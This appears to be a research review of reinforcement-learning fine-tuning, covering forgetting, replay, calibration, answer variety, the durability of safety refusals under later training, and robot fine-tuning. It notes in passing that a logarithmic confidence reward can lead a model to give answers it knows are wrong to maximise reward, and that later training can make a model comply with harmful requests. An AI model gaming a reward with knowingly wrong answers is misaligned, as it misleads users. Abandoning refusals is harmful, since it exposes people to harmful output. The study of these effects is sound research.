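Training in the original order caused more unrecovered loss than training in random order in all six cases, and lower final accuracy in four. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model on programming, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 points in random order. Both copies trained once on the same answers with the same settings, so the order must explain the difference. The test also shows that this kind of forgetting does not require a policy-gradient loss function, although the original order came from GRPO.

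They next saved successful answers during GRPO and added a small supervised loss on them to later updates. The method favours problems that the model recently found difficult, with a waiting period to avoid constant repetition. With an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, the results were:

| Training | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.2 points | 17.5 points | 34.4% |
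| GRPO with replay | 22.1 points | 4.5 points | 41.3% |

Replay reduced the peak gains here but preserved much more of them. It reduced unrecovered loss in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. The exception was a set of arithmetic puzzles on which ordinary GRPO stopped learning within about 150 steps, so there was little gain to lose. Replay raised the final score on those puzzles from 31.8% to 58.6%.

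A KL penalty towards the base model was less dependable. It can protect solutions that the base model already had, but it pulls the model away from solutions learned during training. On programming tasks, where the base model could solve most problems at least occasionally, the penalty preserved much of that ability. On mathematics, it left more of the loss unrecovered than replay did.

### Asking old questions again

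In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) call it correct-set turnover when a model starts solving some problems and stops solving others. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with GRPO and tracked its answers to a separate set of validation problems. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the model kept getting more of the problems it had previously solved wrong. After 450 steps, it had solved roughly 500 of the problems at some point and was getting about 190 of those wrong.

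A method called ReMind brings back training problems that the model once solved in every sampled attempt. Every five steps, these problems replace 10% of the batch. The current model writes new answers, and any problem it no longer solves every time returns to the queue. After the same number of steps, the model had lost about 155 validation problems with ReMind, compared with 190 without it.

Of 1,275 such reviews, 269 (21%) produced both correct and wrong answers. This figure probably overstates the forgetting, because a model that passes one group of attempts may not always solve the problem. A model with a constant success rate of 97% would fail at least once in eight attempts 22% of the time.

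Better evidence comes from Qin and colleagues, who started from the same checkpoint and reviewed the same problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell behind that of immediate review.

ReMind averaged 64.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 60.3% for GRPO. Reviewing random earlier problems raised the average to 62.9%, so most of the improvement came from returning to old problems at all. Choosing at random from the problems the model had mastered did no better, at 62.4%. ReMind's further gain therefore seems to come from its queue, which keeps bringing back problems the model has started to get wrong. Longer training with GRPO was less effective, reaching 49.7% on the validation problems after two passes through the data, compared with 53.9% after one pass with ReMind.

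### Better on one attempt, worse over many

A model can become more accurate on its first attempt while solving fewer problems when given many attempts. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this in tasks where a model acts over several turns, such as calling software functions or shopping on a simulated website. Its main measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts.

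One study compared 14 pretrained models with the versions that their developers had trained further. On the shopping task, the largest Gemma 4 model tested solved 26% of tasks every time after this training, up from 0%, but it failed all 128 attempts on 44% of tasks, up from 12.4%.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of policy gradients, because developers often combine reinforcement learning with other methods and do not fully disclose how they train their models. The pretrained models were also given a special prompt and software that interpreted their commands more leniently. Oh and colleagues therefore ran PPO and GRPO themselves on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in two puzzle games, averaged over five runs.

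| Training | Sokoban, 1 attempt | Sokoban, 128 attempts | FrozenLake, 1 attempt | FrozenLake, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| PPO with adaptive sampling | 61.1 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| GRPO with adaptive sampling | 39.1 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 81.2 |

Adaptive sampling makes the model's choices less random on tasks it usually solves and more random on tasks it usually fails, which produces more successes to learn from on the harder tasks. It reduced the loss of skills measured over 128 attempts in every case and improved first-attempt accuracy, so some of the loss came from how training collected answers.

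To summarise the effect, Oh and colleagues calculate how much a model benefits from repeated attempts:

S(K) = [1/(K − 1)] · Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

The sharpening tax is S(K) for the pretrained model minus S(K) for the trained one. It was positive in 36 of 42 model-benchmark combinations at K = 128. But a positive tax does not always mean a model has lost an ability. If training raised the success rate on every task from 50% to 90%, the tax would still be positive, because the model would need fewer attempts after a failure. The fall in pass@128 is more direct evidence of loss.

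### Would value-based training share the causes?

With a pass-or-fail reward, small, exact policy-gradient steps on a single problem never lower the model's success rate on that problem. If the model stops solving a problem it used to solve, there must be another cause, such as sampling noise, large steps or weights shared with other problems.

Value-based training that updates the language model would also change weights shared across problems, so learning one problem could interfere with another. Freezing the language model prevents this in its own weights, but the separate value network could still forget which actions led to success.

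Policy-gradient training loses some skills partly because the reward gives no credit for skills outside the training task. A reward for answering medical questions does not encourage a model to keep counting objects correctly, whichever algorithm uses it. But this does not explain all the losses, because Shen and colleagues' models forgot how to solve the same kinds of problems they were rewarded for solving.

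Narrow training data is the best-supported explanation for losses on unrelated tasks. Pretraining text and random anchors both reduced these losses by adding inputs from outside the training task, while KL penalties on the training prompts were much less effective. A value-based method tied to its base model only on those prompts would have the same weakness. Random anchors could be added to any loss function that updates the language model. Kumar and colleagues tested them with supervised fine-tuning, where the worst loss on a task fell from 79% to 9%, but did not test them with value-based training.

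Longer training can make forgetting worse. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of PPO-ptx training on the smallest model, its SQuAD and DROP scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them, even though PPO-ptx mixes pretraining text into training. Value-based methods can learn more from each answer by reusing it, but this may not reduce the number of weight updates, and each update can disturb other skills.

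### What stored answers could change

Off-policy value learning has a potential advantage here because it can train on stored data, as it routinely does in areas such as games and robotics. Suppose a model once solved a problem, and its answer was stored with a reward of 1. If later training lowers the answer's estimated value to 0.6, replaying the answer produces an error of 0.4 and corrects the estimate. This works even if the current model would almost never write that answer again, whereas ordinary GRPO would first have to sample another correct answer.

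Shen and colleagues give GRPO a similar benefit by adding a supervised loss that trains the model to imitate stored successes. Q-learning would not need this loss and could also learn from stored failures. But the store would have to keep old successes long enough, and replaying mathematics answers would not directly protect translation or counting.

Even with a correct value, an answer that is very rare in the base model can remain unlikely under a base-weighted policy. A greedy policy would choose it every time but would be more vulnerable to errors in the values.

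None of these six studies tested a value-based method for choosing actions, so they do not show whether the replay such methods usually use would prevent more forgetting. Replay already helps GRPO, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same stored answers and measure their unrecovered loss and their scores on unrelated tasks.

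## Calibration, variety of answers and learned norms

A model can keep its benchmark scores and still become overconfident, give less varied answers or stop refusing harmful requests. Rewarding correct answers directly causes some of these changes, so they can appear under both policy-gradient and value-based training.

### Three kinds of confidence

If a model answers "Paris" in 70 out of 100 attempts, its sampling confidence in that answer is 70%. For a one-token answer, this is the token's probability. A model can also state its confidence in words, for example by adding "I am 70% sure". A value network separately predicts how likely an answer is to earn the reward. These three numbers can disagree, and reward training affects them differently.

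As in the earlier yes-or-no example, a reward for correct answers favours always giving the more likely answer. Suppose that, on questions the model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A calibrated model that samples its answers is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always answers A is right 70%.

With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the original 7-to-3 odds by exp(0.4/β), where 0.4 is the difference in average reward between the two answers.

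| Policy | How often it answers A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 58% |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 1 | 77.7% | 61.1% |
| KL-penalised optimum, β = 0.1 | 99.2% | 69.7% |
| Greedy policy | 100% | 70% |

At β = 0.1, the model's sampling confidence in A is 29 points too high. A policy gradient and a base-weighted value-based method have the same optimum, so both become overconfident if they reach it. Without a penalty, a policy gradient moves towards sampling A 100% of the time, and a greedy policy does so as soon as it ranks A above B. Because A earns more on average, this shift does not depend on the update rule, unlike the crowding-out of equally good answers.

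The original confidence may still be recoverable. Sampling at temperature T divides the logarithm of the odds by T. In the example with β = 0.1, a temperature of 5.7 brings 99.2% back to 70%. The same temperature gives the more likely answer a probability of about 60% on questions where it is right 60% of the time, and about 86% where it is right 90% of the time, so one setting corrects most of the error. In practice, a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful and harmless, on three evaluations in 2022.

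Adjusting the temperature cannot restore the model's uncertainty to a greedy policy, whose probabilities are exactly 1 and 0. But an accurate Q-function retains that uncertainty, because it gives A a value of 0.7 and B a value of 0.3.

### Calibration before and after reward training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that, on part of MMLU, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often each option was right. Post-training made the match significantly worse. It also made GPT-4 much better at avoiding the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so a model can become more truthful while becoming less well calibrated. OpenAI's post-training combined rewards based on human feedback with separate rewards for refusing harmful requests, and the comparison doesn't show which part affected calibration.

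Longer answers are harder to assess because the same answer can be written in many ways. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident.

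One explanation for the base models' calibration is the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 70% on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining therefore tends to remove such errors when the model can easily detect them. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss, whereas rewarding correct answers gives the model no credit for calibration.

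A comparison of three related seven-billion-parameter Mistral models fits this explanation. The base model and its supervised version were better calibrated than a version that was also trained on preferences with DPO. Supervised training can preserve calibration fairly well, even though it often causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. But DPO is not a standard policy-gradient method, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about PPO or GRPO.

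Reasoning before answering can worsen calibration even without reward training. On GSM8K, base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident: their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that the model cannot predict which answer it will reach until it has reasoned, so pretraining cannot easily correct the mismatch. A study of how reward training affects calibration therefore has to use the same style of answer before and after training.

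Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the effect of GRPO directly by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics and testing it on five sets of competition problems. The overconfidence measure in the table covers only groups of answers where confidence was higher than accuracy. The last row is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

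| Measure | Token-based, before | Token-based, after | Stated, before | Stated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Separation of right from wrong | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

The overall calibration error fell, although Ma and colleagues describe the result as a decline in calibration. Accuracy, measured without asking the model to state its confidence, rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, closer to the model's already high confidence. On problems from the 2024 AIME, average token-based confidence rose from about 0.88 to 0.98. The clearest loss, shown in the last row, is that both kinds of confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Changing the temperature alone would not necessarily reverse this.

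### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to write an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, then give the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

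p² − (q − p)²

For any answer, the expected score is highest when q = p. With q set to p, the best answer is the one with the largest p. In the example, answering A with a stated confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49, claiming certainty about A earns 0.40, and answering B with a stated confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09.

The correctness term c is essential because, with the Brier score alone, A would earn at most −0.21, while a deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn a perfect score of 0. Damani and colleagues point out that even with the correctness term, the logarithmic score can reward wrong answers because its penalties have no limit. If the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model earns more by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence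 calibration* (2026) gives general conditions for rewarding accuracy and calibration together, along with rewards that deliberately favour overconfidence or underconfidence.

The Brier reward does not calibrate sampling confidence. The best possible rewards for A and B are 0.49 and 0.09, a difference of 0.4, which is also the difference between their chances of being right. If the stated confidence is accurate, the optimum at β = 0.1 is still to answer A 99.2% of the time, now with a stated confidence of 70%. A value-based method trained on this reward would have the same optimum.

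Damani and colleagues tested the reward with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, without a KL penalty. They used questions from HotpotQA, which require information from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They also tested the models on six other question sets. The table includes a separate classifier that estimates whether the ordinary GRPO model's answer is right.

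| Source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's statement | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Statement after ordinary GRPO | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Classifier for the same GRPO model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Statement after GRPO with the Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

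After ordinary GRPO, the model's calibration error matched its share of wrong answers on both HotpotQA and the other tasks, as it would if the model always stated full confidence. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The token probabilities in its answers were about as overconfident but separated right from wrong fairly well, with a score of 0.72. The model had therefore kept some information about its uncertainty that its stated confidence did not reflect.

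Researchers disagree about whether the Brier reward lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell by less than one point in Damani and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA and mathematics. Ma and colleagues measured 32.8% accuracy on the 2024 AIME with the method, against 40.0% with GRPO, though that competition has only 30 problems. They attribute the drop to a conflict between gradients. In an overconfident model, the quickest way to lower average confidence is to produce fewer high-confidence answers, but those answers are also more often right. This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' proof, because the proof concerns the best final policy and the conflict arises during training.

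Ma and colleagues avoid the conflict by applying the correctness reward only to the answer's tokens and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. They compare the stated confidence with a mixture of the answer's own result and its group's success rate. With this method, accuracy stayed at 60.8% and the calibration error fell to 0.128. When they trained the confidence on off-policy data instead, accuracy fell to 56.3% and the error rose to 0.223, so off-policy data can harm calibration even under a policy gradient.

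Calibration also depends on the choice of policy-gradient method. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models with a logarithmic score to predict the probability of uncertain events. PPO and the related method RLOO produced well-calibrated forecasts, but GRPO's were highly overconfident because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the model's forecasts are all close to 70%. Slightly higher forecasts earn a little more when the event happens and lose about 2.3 times as much when it does not. The event happens about 2.3 times as often as it does not, so these effects balance and the forecast should stay at 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the more frequent outcome pushes the forecast upwards.

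Policy-gradient training is also harder when a model almost always states the same confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this limits exploration, since training rarely samples the lower confidence levels it should reward. A supervised stage that first spread out the stated confidence improved results across 16 benchmarks. However, when Damani and colleagues began one run with supervised training on 500 uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, calibration on unfamiliar tasks improved but accuracy there fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without this stage.

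Value-based training could avoid the exploration problem. Once a grader has marked an answer, the Brier formula gives the reward for every stated confidence, including levels the model never sampled. A Q-function could learn from all these rewards at once. This is an inference from the formula. A policy-gradient method could use the same calculation to train only the confidence tokens.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to calibrate the model's sampled answers instead of the confidence it states as a number. It adds a reward when a correct answer agrees with the others in its group and when a wrong answer disagrees with them. If this works, a wrong answer should rarely dominate the samples, and the level of agreement becomes a useful measure of confidence.

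### What action values say about confidence

When a token's probability encodes an action value, it no longer has its usual meaning. Under Q-SFT, for example, A would get a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, its value times its frequency in the data, and B would get 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A's 49% is neither how often the dataset contains A nor how often A is right.

ShiQ and KLQ instead express values through the ratio between the new policy and the base model. At β = 0.1, their best policy answers A 99.2% of the time. A developer who has kept the base model can calculate the difference in value between A and B:

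β · (log(π_A/π_base,A) − log(π_B/π_base,B)) = 0.4

The same calculation works for a policy-gradient model that has reached the KL-penalised optimum. So in theory, neither family of methods destroys the information about which answer is more likely to be right. Real models stop short of the optimum and have estimation errors, so the recovered difference may be wrong.

A separate value network can be well calibrated if it learns directly from outcomes. Q♯, for example, predicts the probability that the base model will finish an answer correctly. Log loss and squared error are proper scoring rules, so under either one the best prediction for an answer that succeeds 70% of the time is 0.7. The closest measured case is Damani and colleagues' classifier, which had as many parameters as the model it judged. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07, compared with 0.37 for the model's own stated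 confidence, but rose to 0.24 on unfamiliar tasks. The classifier judged finished answers, so these results do not show how well a value network would judge partial ones.

An accurate prediction can also become wrong once the system uses it. In the earlier two-branch example, the base model succeeds on the right branch only 5% of the time, but with exact Q♯ guidance at β = 0.1, the system succeeds there more than 99.9% of the time. A value network that correctly predicts 5% for the base model is therefore badly underconfident about the guided system. Training on answers that the guided system finishes by itself would provide the right outcomes for estimating confidence.

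Not every action value is a probability, either. The KL-regularised value of that branch is 0.70 because it gives extra weight to rare successes that guidance can make common, but 0.70 is not the chance of success under either the base model or the guided system. The maximum in Q-learning tends to make values too high, and conservative Q-learning deliberately makes them too low. Such values may rank answers well but still need separate calibration before anyone uses them as probabilities.

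### How many different answers remain

Overconfidence on a single question is closely related to a loss of variety, but variety also matters when many answers are good. A writing assistant, for example, should be able to suggest several summaries of the same article. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured variety by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. They compared a supervised seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a version trained further with PPO.

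The PPO summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues found a much smaller difference between the two models when comparing summaries of different posts. They also found no clear difference in initial tests on following instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts better. However, PPO's summaries were better, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were absent from training.

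Part of the loss of variety follows from scoring summaries with a reward model. At the setting Kirk and colleagues used, β = 0.05, if two summaries are equally likely at first and one scores 0.2 higher, the optimum makes it 55 times as likely as the other, even if readers would barely notice a difference. A larger β should reduce this effect, but when Kirk and colleagues increased β, both quality and variety fell. The trained model therefore cannot have been close to the theoretical optimum, and the formula alone does not reliably predict how much variety survives.

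Recent results on reasoning models show a similar pattern. Ma and colleagues found that GRPO reduced the variance of token-based confidence on the 2024 AIME from 0.006 to about 0.001, as nearly all answers moved towards full confidence. This is only an indirect measure of concentration. Oh and colleagues provide more direct evidence from puzzle games, where models trained with PPO and GRPO solved fewer puzzles over 128 attempts even though they solved more on the first.

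Ma and colleagues also prove that, under a pass-or-fail reward, at least one optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. They argue that every optimal policy does this, but a result by Lochab and colleagues rules that out when several answers are correct.

Which training stage reduces variety may also depend on which kind of variety researchers measure. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its complete outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

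For value-based methods, the rule for choosing actions should matter most. A graded reward would reduce the variety of a base-weighted policy's answers, as it does under a policy gradient. A greedy policy gives only one answer to each prompt, but a developer can switch to sampling from the same Q-values without retraining. How varied and sensible the sampled answers are would depend on how accurately the network estimates the value of answers other than the highest-valued one.

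### Safety behaviour under later training

A model's norms often come from reward training. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests. It also rewarded the model for answering harmless ones, because earlier training could make it too cautious. Later training for another purpose can weaken norms learned this way.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied how further training affects learned safety behaviour in Mistral and Qwen models. They first used GRPO to teach the models safe behaviour on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained the models on general instructions, on GSM8K mathematics or, with reinforcement learning, on helpfulness. Safety scores fell as the models moved further from their safety-trained versions, even when the new training was on mathematics problems unrelated to harmful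 requests. The scores fell less in larger models.

Two models that both refuse nearly every harmful request can differ in how easily later training undoes those refusals. Raising compliance to 50% takes a KL change of only 0.51 nats on those requests if the model already complies 10% of the time, but 2.76 nats if it complies 0.1% of the time. In ordinary reward training, there is little gain from removing the last few bad answers, because they hardly affect the average reward.

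Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore maximise the lowest average reward that any later policy could have within a given KL distance. For a current policy π, the worst such policy is proportional to π · exp(−r/λ), which favours low-reward answers. Substituting it into the objective gives

−λ · log E_π[exp(−r/λ)]

up to a constant. They subtract the usual KL penalty towards the model from before safety training, and call the method FRPO. A small λ puts more weight on the worst answers, and a very large λ gives back the ordinary average reward.

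Suppose one policy always gets a reward of 0.8, while another gets 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest. Ordinary training favors the second policy because its average reward is higher, at 0.9. With λ = 0.2, FRPO scores the second policy at only 0.45 and the first still at 0.8, so it ranks the consistent policy higher.

FRPO with λ = 0.2 preserved more refusals than GRPO after later training on general instructions and on mathematics. It also did better across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings. This was not because the FRPO models learned less from the later training, since after the mathematics stage the Mistral models scored 56.2% on GSM8K with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO. When the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, a smaller λ again protected safety but made the model slightly less helpful.

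FRPO also preserved more of a model's mathematical skill than GRPO did. Sabbaghi and colleagues used each method to train a model to about 73% on MATH, then fine-tuned it on programming examples. The GRPO model's mathematics score fell to 42.3%, while the score of the FRPO model with λ = 2 fell to 64.5%. Their programming scores were almost identical, at 62.5% and 62.4%.

The theory does not guarantee this protection. It limits the KL divergence over a whole answer, but Sabbaghi and colleagues chose λ using the divergence per token. Their upper figure of 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over a 100-token answer, enough to make almost any behaviour common. The evidence for FRPO therefore comes from the experiments, in which later training was not aimed at the worst possible change.

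FRPO and GRPO are both policy-gradient methods, so the comparison does not show whether value-based training would produce more durable norms. FRPO's objective could also be used in value-based training. It is the soft maximum used in value guidance with its sign reversed, so a value network could learn it from the outcomes of finished answers in the same way.

Later value-based training could also weaken norms that a policy gradient taught. If that training updates the model's weights under a KL penalty, a model that very rarely gives harmful answers should again be harder to change. But a policy that acts greedily on a new Q-function will always comply with a harmful request if the function assigns compliance a slightly higher value than refusal, however rarely the safety-trained model complied.

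## Pretrained game-playing and robot policies

Researchers in games and robotics have fine-tuned pretrained policies with both policy gradients and learned Q-functions. They have seen value-based fine-tuning fail in ways that are mostly still only predicted for language models.

### Skills that fade before the agent needs them

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, fine-tuned pretrained agents in three environments.

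| Environment | Algorithm | Pretrained skill | What the agent still had to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Asynchronous PPO | Imitating a rule-based bot, for about 5,000 points | Getting past the first level reliably |
| Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game | PPO with a bonus for exploration | Playing from Room 7 onwards | The rooms before Room 7 |
| Simulated robot arm, four tasks in a row | Soft actor-critic | Removing a bolt from a wall, then pushing an object around a wall | Hammering a nail, then pushing an object into place |

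Soft actor-critic (SAC), the value-based method here, learns a Q-function from stored experience and trains a policy towards the plain Boltzmann distribution over the Q-values, so nothing in its objective keeps the policy close to the pretrained one.

In all three environments, the agent has to get through early situations before it can use what it learned in pretraining. While the robot arm practised hammering, the updates changed the weights it needed for later tasks. After 100,000 training steps, its success at pushing an object around a wall had fallen to zero, although the policy still gave some of the correct actions a high probability. When the arm reached that task, it relearned it slowly and found a different solution. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better overall than training from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent first reached Room 7 after about 20 million steps. Its success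 rate there had already dropped by then and never returned to its original level.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested two imitation losses as remedies. Both penalise the forward KL divergence from the pretrained policy to the current one. Kickstarting applies the penalty in situations the current agent encounters, while behavioural cloning applies it in stored situations from pretraining.

Kickstarting worked best in NetHack, where the score rose above 10,000 points, twice the previous record for a neural network. But it preserved the agent's skill at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, poorly, because the agent rarely got that far early in training. Kickstarting failed completely in the other two environments because it made the agent copy the pretrained policy even in the early situations, which that policy had never learned to handle. Behavioural cloning avoided this problem,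 and with it the robot arm completed all four tasks in 80% of attempts.

Keeping pretraining examples in SAC's replay buffer was the second-best remedy for the robot arm. This supports the idea that value-based methods can protect old skills by reusing stored experience. PPO cannot easily do the same because it trains on fresh data.

Experiments by Wołczyk and colleagues show that both PPO and SAC can destroy useful pretrained behaviour. They do not show which family forgets more, because the algorithm changed along with the environment. Wołczyk and colleagues also measured performance only on the new task, so they counted a lost skill only if that task required it. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure in Video PreTraining, a model that learned to play Minecraft from videos. Without a KL constraint towards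 the pretrained model, reward training made some progress and then collapsed.

### When the Q-values are too low

Another failure is specific to value-based methods and occurs when pretraining also produces a Q-function. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found that the values from conservative Q-learning (CQL) could be far below the rewards the policy earned. When online training began on a simulated pick-and-place task, the success rate fell, then recovered while the Q-values rose to a realistic range.

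Suppose the pretrained policy usually takes an action worth 0.8, but the Q-function estimates its value at only 0.2. The robot then tries another action, worth 0.4. Once the estimate for that action approaches 0.4, it exceeds the estimate for the better action, and a greedy policy switches to the worse one. The policy improves again only after new experience has corrected the estimate for the better action.

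Base weighting reduces this effect. If the pretrained policy took the better action 90% of the time and the worse one 10%, a base-weighted Boltzmann policy with these estimates and β = 0.1 would still take the better action 55% of the time. With correct values, it would do so 99.8% of the time.

Policy-gradient fine-tuning is less vulnerable to this problem because a baseline that is too low does not change the expected update on fresh samples.

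### A lower limit for the Q-values

Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, corrects the Q-value scale during offline training. "Calibrated" here has nothing to do with a model's confidence in its answers. It means that the estimated value of the learned policy π is at least the true value of a weaker reference policy μ:

E_π[Q(s,a)] ≥ V^μ(s)

The reference is usually the policy that collected the dataset, whose value researchers can estimate from the rewards recorded there. Cal-QL changes only the first term of CQL's penalty, the average Q-value of the policy's actions:

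average of max(Q(s,a), V^μ(s)) − average Q over the actions in the data

When Q(s,a) falls below V^μ(s), the maximum no longer depends on it, so the penalty stops pushing it down.

If the reference policy earns 0.5 on average in the example, the estimate for the better action should stay at 0.5 or above, so the action worth 0.4 no longer looks better. An action worth 0.6 could still displace the better one, because the better action's estimate can fall below 0.6. Cal-QL therefore limits how bad a mistaken switch can be but does not rule one out. With a neural network, this limit holds only approximately.

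The table shows scores out of 100 before and after online fine-tuning. IQL, or implicit Q-learning, is another offline method. The pen task uses a simulated robotic hand, and the kitchen task requires a robot arm to complete four actions.

| Method | Average over 11 tasks | Turning a pen | Kitchen, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 → 71 | 55 → 13 | 56 → 50 |
| IQL | 50 → 69 | 88 → 92 | 48 → 48 |
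| CQL, then SAC | 42 → 29 | 48 → 10 | 59 → 1 |
| Cal-QL | 44 → 90 | 79 → 99 | 38 → 80 |

CQL's average performance rose despite the early drops, so the damage was often temporary, but on the pen task CQL never recovered. Switching from CQL to SAC, which has no conservative penalty, lowered the average even though training still included the old data.

Cal-QL helped most when the dataset was narrow. On a maze task with varied data, CQL's Q-values already had about the right scale, and the two methods performed similarly.

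### Warming up before the first update

Nakamoto and colleagues mixed old data into training throughout fine-tuning. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, tested fine-tuning without the old data. On another version of the kitchen task, CQL and IQL fell to almost 0% success as soon as fine-tuning began and never recovered. Cal-QL also fell at first, but later returned to about its pretrained level and didn't improve much beyond it.

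Conservative pretraining often makes the Q-value of the next action too low in a new situation. Training uses that value in the Bellman target, so it lowers the value of the action that led there, which in turn lowers later targets. Zhou and colleagues call this a downward spiral. If the conservative penalty stays on during fine-tuning, it pushes the values of untried actions down further.

The Q-function also became less accurate in the old situations. Its errors there were larger when each batch contained less old data, although its errors on new data stayed small. A low training loss on new data is therefore no evidence that the Q-function is still accurate in the old situations.

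The remedy, Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL), begins by running the frozen pretrained policy for 5,000 steps. SAC then starts from the pretrained policy and Q-function and trains on this experience plus the new experience it collects. The old dataset is no longer needed. WSRL also uses ten Q-networks to average out some of the value errors, and makes four updates per environment step.

WSRL still got worse at first, but it recovered quickly and then outperformed the other methods. Without the warm-up, results were worse or varied much more between runs. Replacing the warm-up with the same number of steps from the old dataset worked less well, so the benefit came from experience that matched the pretrained policy's behaviour.

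Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes. The pretrained policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of training, it succeeded in all 20. A method that trained from scratch with the same prior data succeeded in none after 50 minutes.

During the initial drop, WSRL's policy stayed close to the pretrained one in situations relevant to fine-tuning but moved away from it in others. This is fine if the robot will only do one task, and both papers used the same task for pretraining and fine-tuning. But a general assistant might still need the pretrained behaviour in those other situations.

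### Policy gradients on robot models

Many newer robot policies start from a model trained on images and text. Developers then train it on robot demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements, producing a vision-language-action model. According to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), this training largely erases the original model's ability to answer questions about images and text. Much of the loss therefore happens before any reward training.

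Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared PPO, GRPO and DPO on the robot model OpenVLA in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* PPO was the most successful on simulated pick-and-place tasks. It did about as well as supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 demonstrations in the training setting, and 42.6% better with unfamiliar objects and tables. These tests measured how well the new skill generalises, not whether the robot retained older skills.

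The PPO version added a small value head to the policy network. Using a separate network for the value function produced similar rewards but made training 35% slower and used 83% more memory. In this case, at least, sharing weights with a value function did not hurt the policy's performance on the new task.

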